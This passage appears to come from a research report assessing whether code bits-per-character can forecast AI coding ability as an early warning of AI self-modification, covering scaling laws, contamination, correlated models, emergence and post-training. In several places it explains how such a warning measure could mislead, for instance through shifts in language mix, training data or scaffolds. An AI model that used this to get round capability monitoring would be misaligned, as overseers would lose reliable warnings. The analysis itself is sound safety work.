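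Their remedy, which they call format annealing, is a short round of fine-tuning meant to teach the test format without teaching any programming. Every model trained on the same 4,995 examples, which were drawn from public data of a kind the models had probably already seen and rewritten in the test format. Training stopped once about 1% or fewer of a model's answers were empty. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to one. The examples included solved coding problems, so the training may also have taught some programming.

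The team then tested the models in several programming languages on writing code, repairing it, explaining it, and reasoning about how it behaves. They measured BPC on GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024 and on a private collection of code. The correlation between BPC and the logarithm of the score was −0.956 with either collection.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that equal falls in BPC multiply the score by the same factor. If a fall of 0.05 raises a score from 20% to 30%, the next fall of 0.05 raises it from 30% to 45%, so the same fall adds more points when the model is already stronger. This would matter for a warning measure, because small improvements in compression among the strongest models would go with large improvements in programming, which the older linear fit would underestimate.

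The evidence that the logarithmic curve fits better than the straight line is weak. The team chose the logarithm after comparing how well the score and its logarithm fitted BPC, and reports an error of 5.7% for the logarithmic fit on the public files. But that error is in units of the logarithm of the score, while the straight line's error of 4 points is in units of the score itself, so the two errors don't show which fit is better.

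Huang and colleagues' table allows a fairer comparison. A logarithmic fit to their 28 models has a correlation of −0.940, against −0.937 for the line, which is no real difference. Its error is 0.15 in natural logarithms and 0.066 in base-10 logarithms, but converted back into scores it is 4.9 points, slightly worse than the line's 4.0. (The line has an advantage in that last comparison, because least squares chose it to minimize error in points.)

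So the older data don't show whether the relationship is a line or a curve. At 0.20 BPC, slightly better than any model in the table, the line predicts a score of 54% and the curve predicts 69%. The curve reaches 100% at 0.16 BPC, and the line only at 0.009. The models already measured give little basis for choosing between the two when forecasting the next generation.

The fit is also worse for individual tasks. Code repair showed the most scatter, which the team attributes to a small number of difficult test cases. The fit was good for Python but poor for SQL, the language of database queries, probably because the models had trained mainly on Python. Averaging over many tasks cancels noise, which accounts for some of the strength of the overall correlation. The weak result on repair is the main problem for forecasting self-modification, since an agent that changes its own software spends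 most of its effort editing existing code. The team says the fit is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's ability from its BPC.

### Relatives in the data

In Huang and colleagues' results, all three versions of DeepSeek-Coder lie above the line, by four to eight points. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek trained them on private data that resembles HumanEval and MBPP, but they had no way to check. That may be true, but it probably isn't the full explanation, because DeepSeek's two general-purpose models also lie above the line. One of them, DeepSeek-LLM-67B, scored 8.3 points higher than predicted, the largest gap among the 28 models. Nine of Meta's ten models lie below the line. On average, a DeepSeek model scored about eight points more than a Meta model with the same BPC.

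A warning threshold based on one developer's models can be badly wrong for another's. A correlation across 28 models also provides less evidence than 28 independent models would, because models from the same developer share data, code and design choices, and so tend to deviate from the trend line together.

Other research also finds that related models behave similarly. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compared 20 variants of one model family and found correlations of 0.85 to 0.94 between any two variants' patterns of right and wrong answers, with the higher values among variants that shared training data. Even unrelated models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement was more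 likely between models that shared a developer or an architecture. *Information Capacity* (2025), which scores models by how well they compress text for the computation they use, finds that models of different sizes in one series get similar scores.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the cost. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

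n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to five language models that each judged the same software packages. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so five models were worth 1.6 independent judgments.

Suppose deviations from Huang and colleagues' line had a correlation of 0.5 among models from the same developer and were independent across developers. Meta's ten models would then count as fewer than two independent models, and the whole set of 28 as about eleven. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between compression and benchmark scores, which runs from roughly −0.87 to −0.97, would widen to roughly −0.78 to −0.98. The correlation would still be strong, but eleven data points are very few for finer conclusions, such as which curve fits best or exactly where to put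 a threshold.

### Tests and test files that leaked into training

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can affect both BPC and benchmark scores. Training on the test files helps a model compress them, which lowers its BPC, and training on solutions to the benchmark problems raises its score. Both effects move a model in the direction of the trend, so together they could strengthen the correlation without any gain in programming ability. HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021, and people have posted solutions to them online, so a developer that collects more of GitHub is likely to collect more of both the test files and the solutions.

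Huang and colleagues looked for leaked benchmark problems with a method called Min-K% Prob. It takes the 20% of a problem's tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities, and checks whether even those probabilities are suspiciously high. They found nothing unusual in the coding benchmarks. In mathematics, the results suggested that Alibaba's Qwen models had been trained on the benchmark's training and test problems, and Huang and colleagues left these models out of the mathematics fit. The method detects leaks by comparing models with each other, so it would probably miss a leak that affected all of them.

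Contamination is harder to rule out for the compression measurements. StarCoder2 and Jamba came out in 2024, and the test files date from the summer of 2023, so some of those files could have been in their training data. Jamba lies 8.2 points below the line, further than any other model. Its BPC is very low for its score, as it would be if the model had been trained on the test files. A different mix of training data would have the same effect, and Jamba's unusual architecture might too.

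There is good evidence that leaked benchmark problems affect rankings less than people often assume. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models did on original test questions and on reworded versions of them. A model that has memorized a question should do worse when the wording changes. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect contamination, since a model that researchers had deliberately trained on one test's questions fell 17 places when the questions were reworded. Xiao and Cheng estimate that rankings shift noticeably only when some models gain about 16 percentage points more than others from contamination, and the typical public model was far below that.

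None of the four benchmarks tests programming, and memorized code may behave differently from memorized facts. The result also covers only the models' rankings, not their absolute scores. If all models have seen some of the answers, all scores are too high, and a threshold such as 45% reflects less ability than it appears to. Contamination is unlikely to have created the correlation between BPC and coding scores, but it is a good reason to distrust the exact position of the line.

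### Size and training data

Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two abilities will correlate across a set of models that differ enough in size. If size fully explained the correlation between code compression and benchmark scores, bits per character (BPC) would add no information beyond the parameter count, which anyone can look up for an open model.

Model size explains rather little in Huang and colleagues' data. The logarithm of the parameter count has a correlation of only 0.33 with the coding score, and controlling for size leaves the correlation between BPC and the score almost unchanged, at −0.93. This is because the data include models specialized for code, which can compress code as well as much larger general models. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Falcon-40B have nearly the same BPC (0.316 and 0.320), although Falcon is 30 times as large. DeepSeek-Coder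 scored 32.0% and Falcon scored 20.7%.

Training data is therefore the more important common cause. A developer that trains on more and better code gets a model that both predicts and writes code well. Compression can still forecast benchmark scores without causing them, but only if training data keeps moving both in the same proportion. The gap between DeepSeek and Meta shows that this proportion already varies between developers, and the problem could grow as developers find ways to train models to pass tests by methods that have little to do with predicting files.

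Size matters much more in a newer and larger set of measurements. In *Uncheatable Eval*, the paper behind the leaderboard of the same name, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 base models on text from July 2026. Parameter count alone explained 83% of the variation in how well the models compressed code. Most of the models are general-purpose, and they range from half a billion parameters or less to 36 billion, so they vary more in size and less in how much code they trained on. Data still matters for individual models. Qwen3.5-4B compressed the Python files to 4.83% of their size, slightly better than the 4.91% for OLMo-3-32B, which has almost eight times as many parameters.

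Tan and colleagues also found that the ability to compress code is far from specific to code. Across the 80 models, its correlation with the ability to compress scientific papers was 0.969. Compression of code also predicted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, about as well as compression of scientific papers did. The rank correlations with MMLU scores for individual kinds of technical text all fell between −0.85 and −0.88.

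This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that code compression was a poor guide to general knowledge. A likely explanation is the wider range of model sizes in the newer set, because larger models do better at everything, which raises all the correlations. Either way, a fall in code BPC mostly reflects general improvement, though part of it is more specific. When Tan and colleagues removed each model's overall compression performance, the remainder for code still correlated with the remainder for scientific papers (0.84) but had almost no correlation with the remainder for news (−0.02). That leaves a technical component, but it doesn't separate programming from science.

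### Fresh code, and models nobody outside can measure

Testing on newly written code avoids most of the contamination in compression scores. Tan and colleagues took 500 samples of each of 14 kinds of text and cut each sample to fit within 3,584 tokens under eight tokenizers. They do not guarantee that the text is new to every model, since the same content may have appeared elsewhere earlier. The paper also does not settle the first link, because it compares compression with MMLU and not with any programming test. The strong correlations with coding scores still come from tests on files from 2023 and 2024.

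Compression scores on fresh files aren't comparable with scores on older ones. Llama-2-7B scored 0.354 BPC on Huang and colleagues' code and 0.532 bits per byte on the November 2026 files in Uncheatable Eval's table. The scores for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B rose by almost exactly the same factor, 1.5. The models keep their relative positions, but a threshold of 0.237 from the older files would be meaningless on the newer ones.

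The compression level a model reaches can shift within months. In July 2026, gemma-4-31B compressed new Python code to 4.15% of its size. On the November files, the same model reached only 4.73%, because those files were harder to predict. Qwen3-8B, a model about a quarter as large, had reached 4.73% in July. A workable alarm would therefore have to compare new models with the same reference models on every new batch of files, and go off when a new model beat them by some margin.

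The factor of 1.5 also allows a rough check on whether the old line still holds. It puts gemma-4-31B at about 0.25 BPC on the 2023 files, where the line predicts a coding score of about 42%, lower than DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score in the 2024 study. The conversion is based on three older models, so it may be off. But if gemma-4-31B scores considerably higher than that, as one would expect of a model from 2026, then scores have risen faster than compression, and an alarm based on the old line would go off too late.

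The choice of context length can also change the ranking. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a recurrent model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at all of it. On scientific papers, the recurrent model compressed better by 0.07 percentage points near the start of a document, but worse by 0.37 points between 16 and 32 kilobytes in. An agent working on a large codebase has to use much more context than the 1,900 tokens in Huang and colleagues' test, so a short-context measurement could rank the wrong model higher.

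The November table omits the models that matter most for the forecast. It covers open base models with up to 49 billion parameters. A model from Google's open Gemma series is at the top, but the table has no version of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. BPC requires token probabilities, which the companies do not provide for the base models behind these products, so only they can run the test.

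Even if the companies disclosed their models' sizes, those sizes would not help much in estimating the missing figures. Under Tan and colleagues' fitted formula for code, increasing a model from 30 to 300 billion parameters would reduce the compressed size of code from about 5.1% to 4.6% of the original. The formula's typical error for a single model is 0.45 percentage points, almost as large as that reduction.

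## Training experiments on code loss and ability

Released models differ in size, training data and design, so a correlation between their BPC and their test scores can't show which difference matters. In a training experiment, researchers train the models and change one thing at a time. These experiments show that loss on code falls smoothly as models grow and train on more data. They also show that models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities if they trained on the same data, but can differ widely in ability if they didn't.

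### How code loss falls with scale

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many small models and then use to estimate the loss of a larger one. The most widely used form became popular through DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

In the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, L is the loss on files the model did not train on, N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. A/N^a and B/D^b are the extra loss from the model's limited size and limited data. A and B set the scale of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In theory it comes from the parts of the text that nobody could predict, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of variable name, but in practice it is whatever value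 makes the curve fit best.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on public GitHub code. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and saw 2 to 128 billion tokens. The team measured their losses on 6.3 million tokens of private production code, and fitted this law:

L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983.

The researchers then trained three more models outside the original range to test the scaling law. One had 6.37 billion parameters (N) and trained on 127 billion tokens (D). N^0.4853 is about 57,300, so the size term is 534.374/57,300, or 0.0093. D^0.2983 is about 2,050, so the data term is 76.0743/2,050, or 0.0371. Adding the irreducible loss gives a predicted loss of 0.2657. The measured loss was 0.2568, 3.3% lower than predicted.

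That error is larger than it looks, because most of the predicted loss is the constant 0.2193, which scale does not affect. The formula predicted a loss 0.0464 above that constant, and the actual loss was 0.0375 above it, so the part that depends on scale was about a fifth smaller than predicted.

Luo and colleagues also fitted Farseer, a more flexible formula in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size. It did better on all three test models, which used the same total computation.

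| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Chinchilla prediction | Farseer prediction | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 | 127 | 20 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 | 341 | 150 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 | 567 | 424 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 | 0.2585 |

Farseer's errors are about 1% or less, but the three models' losses are within 2% of each other, so even errors this small can change their ranking. Both formulas correctly rank the middle model as the best but put the other two in the wrong order.

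The formulas disagree much more at larger scales. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 0.23 and Farseer gives about 0.17. If these were BPC figures on Huang and colleagues' files, the difference would correspond to about 14 points on their fitted line. The formulas differ mainly because Farseer's irreducible loss is zero. No model could reach zero loss on human-written code, but Farseer predicted better in the cases Luo and colleagues could check.

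### How code differs from ordinary text

A common rule of thumb for ordinary text, from the Chinchilla work, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Luo and colleagues found that code needs far more. At the computing budget in the table, their fitted optimum was about 150 tokens per parameter, and the model trained at that ratio did have the lowest loss. They attribute this to repetition in code, because a model learns the common patterns early and then needs much more data to encounter anything new.

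They also found that code loss was lower than loss on ordinary text at most scales, and that it was still falling steadily at scales where loss on ordinary text had begun to level off. They had expected the reverse, that larger models would stop improving sooner on code. They suggest that the popular code models of the time were small because good code data was scarce and users wanted fast responses.

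Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% ordinary text, and again with the proportions reversed. Adding text lowered code loss for small models trained on little code. By 0.94 billion parameters, pure code was better at every ratio of code tokens to parameters. Someone who chose the training mixture from an experiment on small models would therefore have chosen the wrong one for larger models.

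The most important result for a warning measure is that very different models can have nearly the same loss. In the table, the 1.34-billion-parameter model's loss is within 0.7% of that of a model almost five times its size, because the smaller model trained on more than four times as much code. Luo and colleagues did not set out to test whether the two models could do the same things.

### Irreducible loss in seven languages

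The irreducible loss also depends on the programming language. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, a different paper with the same main title, trained separate models for seven languages. They combined ten model sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, with six amounts of data, from 2 to 64 billion tokens, for a total of 420 runs. The version published in 2026, *Scaling Laws for Code* by Yang, Guo and colleagues, gives these fitted values:

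| Language | Size exponent | Data exponent | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 0.321 | 1.350 | 0.288 |
| Java | 0.447 | 1.129 | 0.397 |
| Rust | 0.643 | 1.297 | 0.397 |
| Go | 0.845 | 1.149 | 0.414 |
| TypeScript | 0.439 | 1.303 | 0.518 |
| JavaScript | 0.692 | 1.247 | 0.554 |
| Python | 0.221 | 1.217 | 0.566 |

Python's irreducible loss is almost twice that of C#. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the freedom each language gives programmers. C# has strict types and consistent naming conventions, while Python allows many styles. The irreducible loss therefore measures how varied people's code is in a language, and is a poor measure of how hard it is to write a correct program in it.

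Yang and colleagues' fitted values don't support their claims that Python has the highest exponents and that interpreted languages such as Python gain more from scale than compiled languages such as Rust. Python has the lowest size exponent of the seven languages and the third-lowest data exponent.

The data exponents, between 1.1 and 1.35, are also much larger than the 0.2983 in Luo and colleagues' fit. Doubling the training data removes more than half of the data term with the larger exponents, but only 19% with 0.2983. The two teams trained and tested on different code, and Luo and colleagues caution that their fitted values are specific to their own setup. A forecaster therefore can't apply published exponents to another developer's models.

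The irreducible losses also appear not to be true limits. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained models on 128 billion tokens, combining 64 billion in one language with either a repeat of the same data or 64 billion in another language. Every loss they report for Rust (0.379 to 0.395) is below its supposed minimum of 0.397, and every loss for JavaScript (0.513 to 0.542) is below its supposed minimum of 0.554. Unless the two experiments used different test files, the models achieved losses that should have been impossible. An alarm triggered when a model nears the irreducible loss would therefore depend on an estimate that a slightly larger experiment can prove wrong.

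### A lower average without a better model

Because languages have such different losses, the choice of test files can move an average BPC a long way. Suppose a model has reached the fitted irreducible loss in both Python and C#, and a tester measures it on files that are 80% Python and 20% C# by token count. Its average loss is

0.8 × 0.566 + 0.2 × 0.288 = 0.510.

Reversing the proportions lowers the average loss to 0.344 without changing the model. If these losses are in nats per token and both languages average 3.5 characters per token, BPC falls from 0.210 to 0.142. On Huang and colleagues' line, a fall of that size corresponds to a gain of about 17 points in coding score.

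Even moving 10% of the tokens from Python to C# lowers BPC by 0.011, which corresponds to nearly 3 points on the same line. The language mix in a sample of new GitHub projects could easily shift by that much from month to month as languages gain or lose popularity. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting each language separately or keeping the proportions fixed. The Python figure matters most for self-modification, since people write most AI software in Python.

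Separate figures for each language would still depend on the training mix. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, six of seven languages improved when the second half of the training data came from another language instead of repeating the first half. Java improved by as much as 21%, when paired with C#. Python got 1% to 3% worse with five of its six partners. A developer could therefore change a model's Python BPC by adding or removing other languages.

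Average scores can also hide changes in programming ability. Yang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, either shuffling the files or placing each program next to its translation into another language. On MultiPL-E, a set of programming problems in several languages, the average score was 32.5% with shuffled files and 33.8% with paired ones. But pairing raised the Java score from 14.6% to 32.3% and lowered the Python score from 34.2% to 26.2%. Despite its slightly higher average, the model trained on paired files was considerably worse at Python, the language in which it would have to modify itself.

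### Whether equal loss means equal ability

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The team trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same body of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and basic architecture, and varied only model size and the amount of training. They tested the three largest models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, at regular intervals during training.

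On all twelve tests, models with equal losses scored about the same, whether they were small models late in training or large models early in training. The tests covered reading, common sense, general knowledge, exams and arithmetic word problems, but not programming.

On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two of arithmetic problems. On these, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed gradually. The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' text and tokenizer, so a similar threshold for self-modification, if there is one, could fall at a different loss.

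The condition that all models train on the same data is essential. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one part of the training setup at a time. For each setup, they measured how the loss on general text related to the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the model's size, its context length or the settings of the training algorithm made almost no difference to this relationship. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different design, had only a slight effect.

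Changing the training data shifted the whole curve. Three of their models had the same design and 417 million parameters, and had each trained on about 8 billion tokens:

| Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on PIQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
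| The Pile (a mix of sources) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.18 |

The first two models predict general text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages is much better at predicting correct answers. Most of the advantage is on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The C4 model is better on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. The third model has the lowest loss on general text but does worse on the test answers than the first, so using general-text loss as a warning sign would have identified the wrong model.

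Training data alone can therefore produce a gap like the one between DeepSeek's and Meta's models, which had different coding scores at the same BPC. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues used small models and no programming tests, so their results don't show how large the effect is for code.

One experiment measures how well models predict code, though it doesn't test programming either. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed models that other researchers had trained on C4 or on RedPajama, a broader collection. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups had the same relationship between loss and score when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on files in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored far higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in a conversation, RedPajama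 looked like the better training data when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when loss was measured on code.

The likely reason is that RedPajama includes source code and C4 contains very little, so training on RedPajama lowers a model's code loss without improving its conversational ability. Code loss should measure programming ability better than conversational ability. But an agent that modifies itself also has to read instructions, judge what is worth changing and interpret results, and code loss predicts those skills poorly when models are trained on different data.

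### Forecasting a score from a loss

Even when models are trained on the same data, knowing that equal losses go with equal abilities only lets us predict that a new model will match an older one with the same loss. A warning has to cover a model whose loss is lower than any seen before, which requires extrapolating the curve that relates loss to ability.

Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how often this is possible. They looked at 46 tests in an earlier set of experiments and asked whether scores followed a simple curve of the form

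score = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where x is a measure of the model's loss and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, did. On the rest, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

That 39% is specific to one group of models and tests, and some of the irregular results may be due to how the experiments were set up. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while another group with a wider range of losses did show one. CommonsenseQA gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer choices. Better experiments might therefore find more regular trends. But forecasters have to rely on existing experiments, and for most of these tests, a curve fitted to small models would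 have predicted the results of larger ones poorly.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) argues that loss fully captures ability as long as the training data stay fixed, even for abilities that nobody can predict in advance, but that changing the data breaks this correspondence. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tested the first claim on two versions of the transformer that differ in where they normalize the numbers passing between layers. Both versions fell on the same curve of test accuracy against loss.

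The team also found that researchers often get scaling laws wrong because they choose poor settings for their small models, such as a learning rate that is too high. When the team tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Small models are the most sensitive to the choice of settings. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 BPC of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tuned small models carelessly would get a distorted curve and a bad forecast for the large model.

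Even with careful tuning, scaling laws fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave good predictions only up to 268 million, about eight times the largest model in the fit. Beyond that, separate estimates from equally good samples of runs diverged because they had different values for the irreducible loss. The fitted curves eventually predicted lower loss for one of the two transformer designs if each had its own irreducible loss, but for the other if both shared the same one.

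This limits what a developer can learn from code loss. If the training recipe stays the same, the developer can already predict the loss to within a few percent from model size and data, so measuring it adds little. If the training data change, measuring the loss provides new information, but its old relationship to ability may no longer hold.

Loss is most useful when the developer changes the architecture, the training algorithm or its settings but keeps the same data. A lower loss then probably means a more capable model. This applies to one kind of self-modification, in which an AI system rewrites its successor's training code and makes learning more efficient. The successor would reach a lower loss with the same data and computing power, and BPC would reflect the improvement. BPC would be much less reliable if the AI system improved the training data instead.

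### Sudden jumps by arithmetic

An ability that appears suddenly is the most worrying case for an early warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. According to the paper, extending the scores of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

Simple arithmetic can produce a jump of this kind. Suppose a program has 200 tokens that must all be right, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the whole program works is that probability raised to the 200th power. The table also shows shorter and longer programs.

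| Accuracy on each token | 20 tokens all right | 200 tokens all right | 1,000 tokens all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.995 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

As accuracy on each token rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the success rate on the 200-token program rises from 13% to 82%. A test that counts working programs therefore shows a sudden jump even though the model has improved steadily. BPC falls by only a little, less than 0.001 in a file of 3,500 characters.

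A test can also miss progress before the leap. At a per-token accuracy of 0.95, the model would complete about one in 28,500 programs of 200 tokens, and at 0.97 about one in 440. It would most likely score zero on a 100-problem test at either accuracy, even though it is about 65 times as likely to complete each program at the higher one.

In the table, longer tasks become feasible later than shorter ones, which may be one source of warning. A model that succeeds on 82% of 20-token programs and 13% of 200-token programs would have to cut its per-token error rate tenfold to do as well on the longer programs. Developers could therefore use results on short modifications to anticipate results on long ones.

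Real programming differs from this model because errors tend to cluster, many different programs can solve the same problem, and an agent can run its code, notice a failure and fix it. If an agent finds and repairs nine out of ten wrong tokens, its effective accuracy rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and its success rate on the 200-token program rises from 13% to 82%. A better scaffold can therefore raise the success rate as much as a better model would, with no change in BPC.

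### Whether jumps come from the test or the model

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergent abilities are largely a product of how researchers score tests. An all-or-nothing score stays near zero until a model gets nearly everything right. Their remedy was a continuous score that gives credit for partial progress, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. On this view, the scoring method causes the jump in the 200-token example.

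Du and colleagues tested this on their two sets of exam questions. When they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice, the curve was still flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, and rose after that. They also tried the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, where lower is better. It improved even before the loss reached that threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer.

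But a Brier score can improve without the model learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence is right 25% of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 25% has a score of 0.75. The second model has a better (lower) score only because it is less overconfident, not because it has learned more about the subject.

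Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results raise a similar problem. One of their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but its loss on the correct answers fell smoothly along the predicted curve. The model may have been making early progress that didn't appear in its accuracy. Or it may have been learning how answers to science questions usually sound, which would make the wrong options more probable too. A smooth curve is a useful warning only if it tracks the ability, which researchers can check only after some model has acquired that ability.

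There is also a theoretical argument that some jumps are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers, with harder versions requiring more. A model with too few layers could not solve the problem however researchers scored the test. This proves that a sharp limit can exist for at least one artificial task. It is less clear how often such limits matter for programming, where a model can write out intermediate steps or use tools instead of doing everything in one pass.

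*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps in ability but not others. Some jumps remain, for example, when researchers repeat the same training from different random starting points. The runs fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without, and the change looks gradual only when averaged over many runs. A developer who trains one small model to forecast a larger model's abilities could therefore be misled by which group that run falls into.

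Both explanations are probably right for some tasks. Small errors almost certainly multiply in long programs, so part of any jump in self-modification should be predictable with the right measurements. For example, developers could record the probability that each new model assigns to modifications engineers have already made to AI software. That would be more relevant than BPC on ordinary GitHub files, though it would miss modifications that work but look different from the engineers' versions.

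If some jumps come from the model itself, scores on weaker models won't reliably reveal them, and developers have to test each new model directly before giving it access to its own code. In Du and colleagues' experiment, however, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all began to improve on the difficult tests at about the same loss. Once a large model has shown a dangerous ability, it is too late for a warning about that model, but a developer could use its loss to estimate when smaller models trained on the same data will acquire the ability.

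## Changes in ability after pre-training

Most of those experiments ended with pre-training. A coding agent that might modify itself is a post-trained model with tools, so a forecast from BPC also assumes that better base models turn into more capable agents. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) defends a strong form of this assumption. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Controlled studies partly support this. Better base models usually lead to better final models, but two base models with almost the same loss can differ widely in ability after post-training, and sometimes the one with the higher loss becomes more capable.

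### Why a better programmer can be a worse compressor

Post-training usually combines two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning has it attempt problems and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Neither method trains the model to predict ordinary GitHub files.

Suppose programmers write a certain line in ten equally common ways, and only five of them work in a particular program. A base model that has learned these habits perfectly gives each version a probability of 10%. It encodes the line in 3.3 bits and writes a working version half the time. Reinforcement learning then moves 91% of the probability to one working version and leaves 1% for each of the other nine. The model now writes a working line 95% of the time, but it needs an average of 6.0 bits to encode the line as programmers write it.

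Testers avoid this distortion by measuring BPC before post-training, but every agent built from the same base model then gets the same score, whatever its developer has done to it since.

### Perplexity within and between base models

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch, with 1 or 4 billion parameters, to see how each stage of training affects the next. They pre-trained the models on educational web pages, continued with mathematical text, fine-tuned them on solved maths problems and finished with reinforcement learning. Among the post-trained models, perplexity on held-out text was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on reasoning tests. Scores from a separate model that rates answers correlated much more strongly with accuracy, at roughly 0.62 to 0.84 on most of the tests.

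Perplexity therefore ranks post-trained models poorly. This result is weaker evidence against the forecast, because the forecast uses the scores of base models and the held-out text was not a collection of code. Other results from the same experiments support the forecast. The table compares five base models that went through the same later stages. The general score is the average of six tests of common sense and school science, taken right after pre-training.

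| Base model | General score after pre-training | Maths score after fine-tuning | Maths score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 50.2% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 1 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 51.9% | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 52.3% | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 52.5% | 14.1% | 20.1% |
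| 4 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 55.3% | 22.0% | 27.8% |

The models rank in almost the same order after post-training as they did after pre-training. Qi and colleagues don't calculate the correlation between the general score and the final maths score, but from these figures it is 0.96, or 0.85 without the strongest model. Reinforcement learning added between 4 and 6 points to each model, while the best and worst base models were already 11 points apart after fine-tuning. The sample is only five small models, and the general score measures accuracy, not loss. Still, we would expect this result if post-training mostly drew on what the base model had learned.

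The term "base model" also doesn't specify when to measure. In the same experiments, training one model on 50 billion tokens of mathematical text between pre-training and fine-tuning raised its score on grade-school problems from 6% to 19%, while its general scores slipped. A developer could specialize a model in code the same way. That would probably lower its code BPC, so a tester who measured before the extra training would miss the improvement.

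### A higher loss and a better final model

Weight decay is a standard training setting that shrinks each of a model's weights slightly at every step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained groups of models that differed only in this setting, then fine-tuned them on the same tasks. In one group, each model had a billion parameters and trained on 140 tokens per parameter. The loss after pre-training was 2.6088 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, the 0.3 and 1.0 models both did noticeably better than the 0.1 model despite their higher losses, and the 0.3 model did best.

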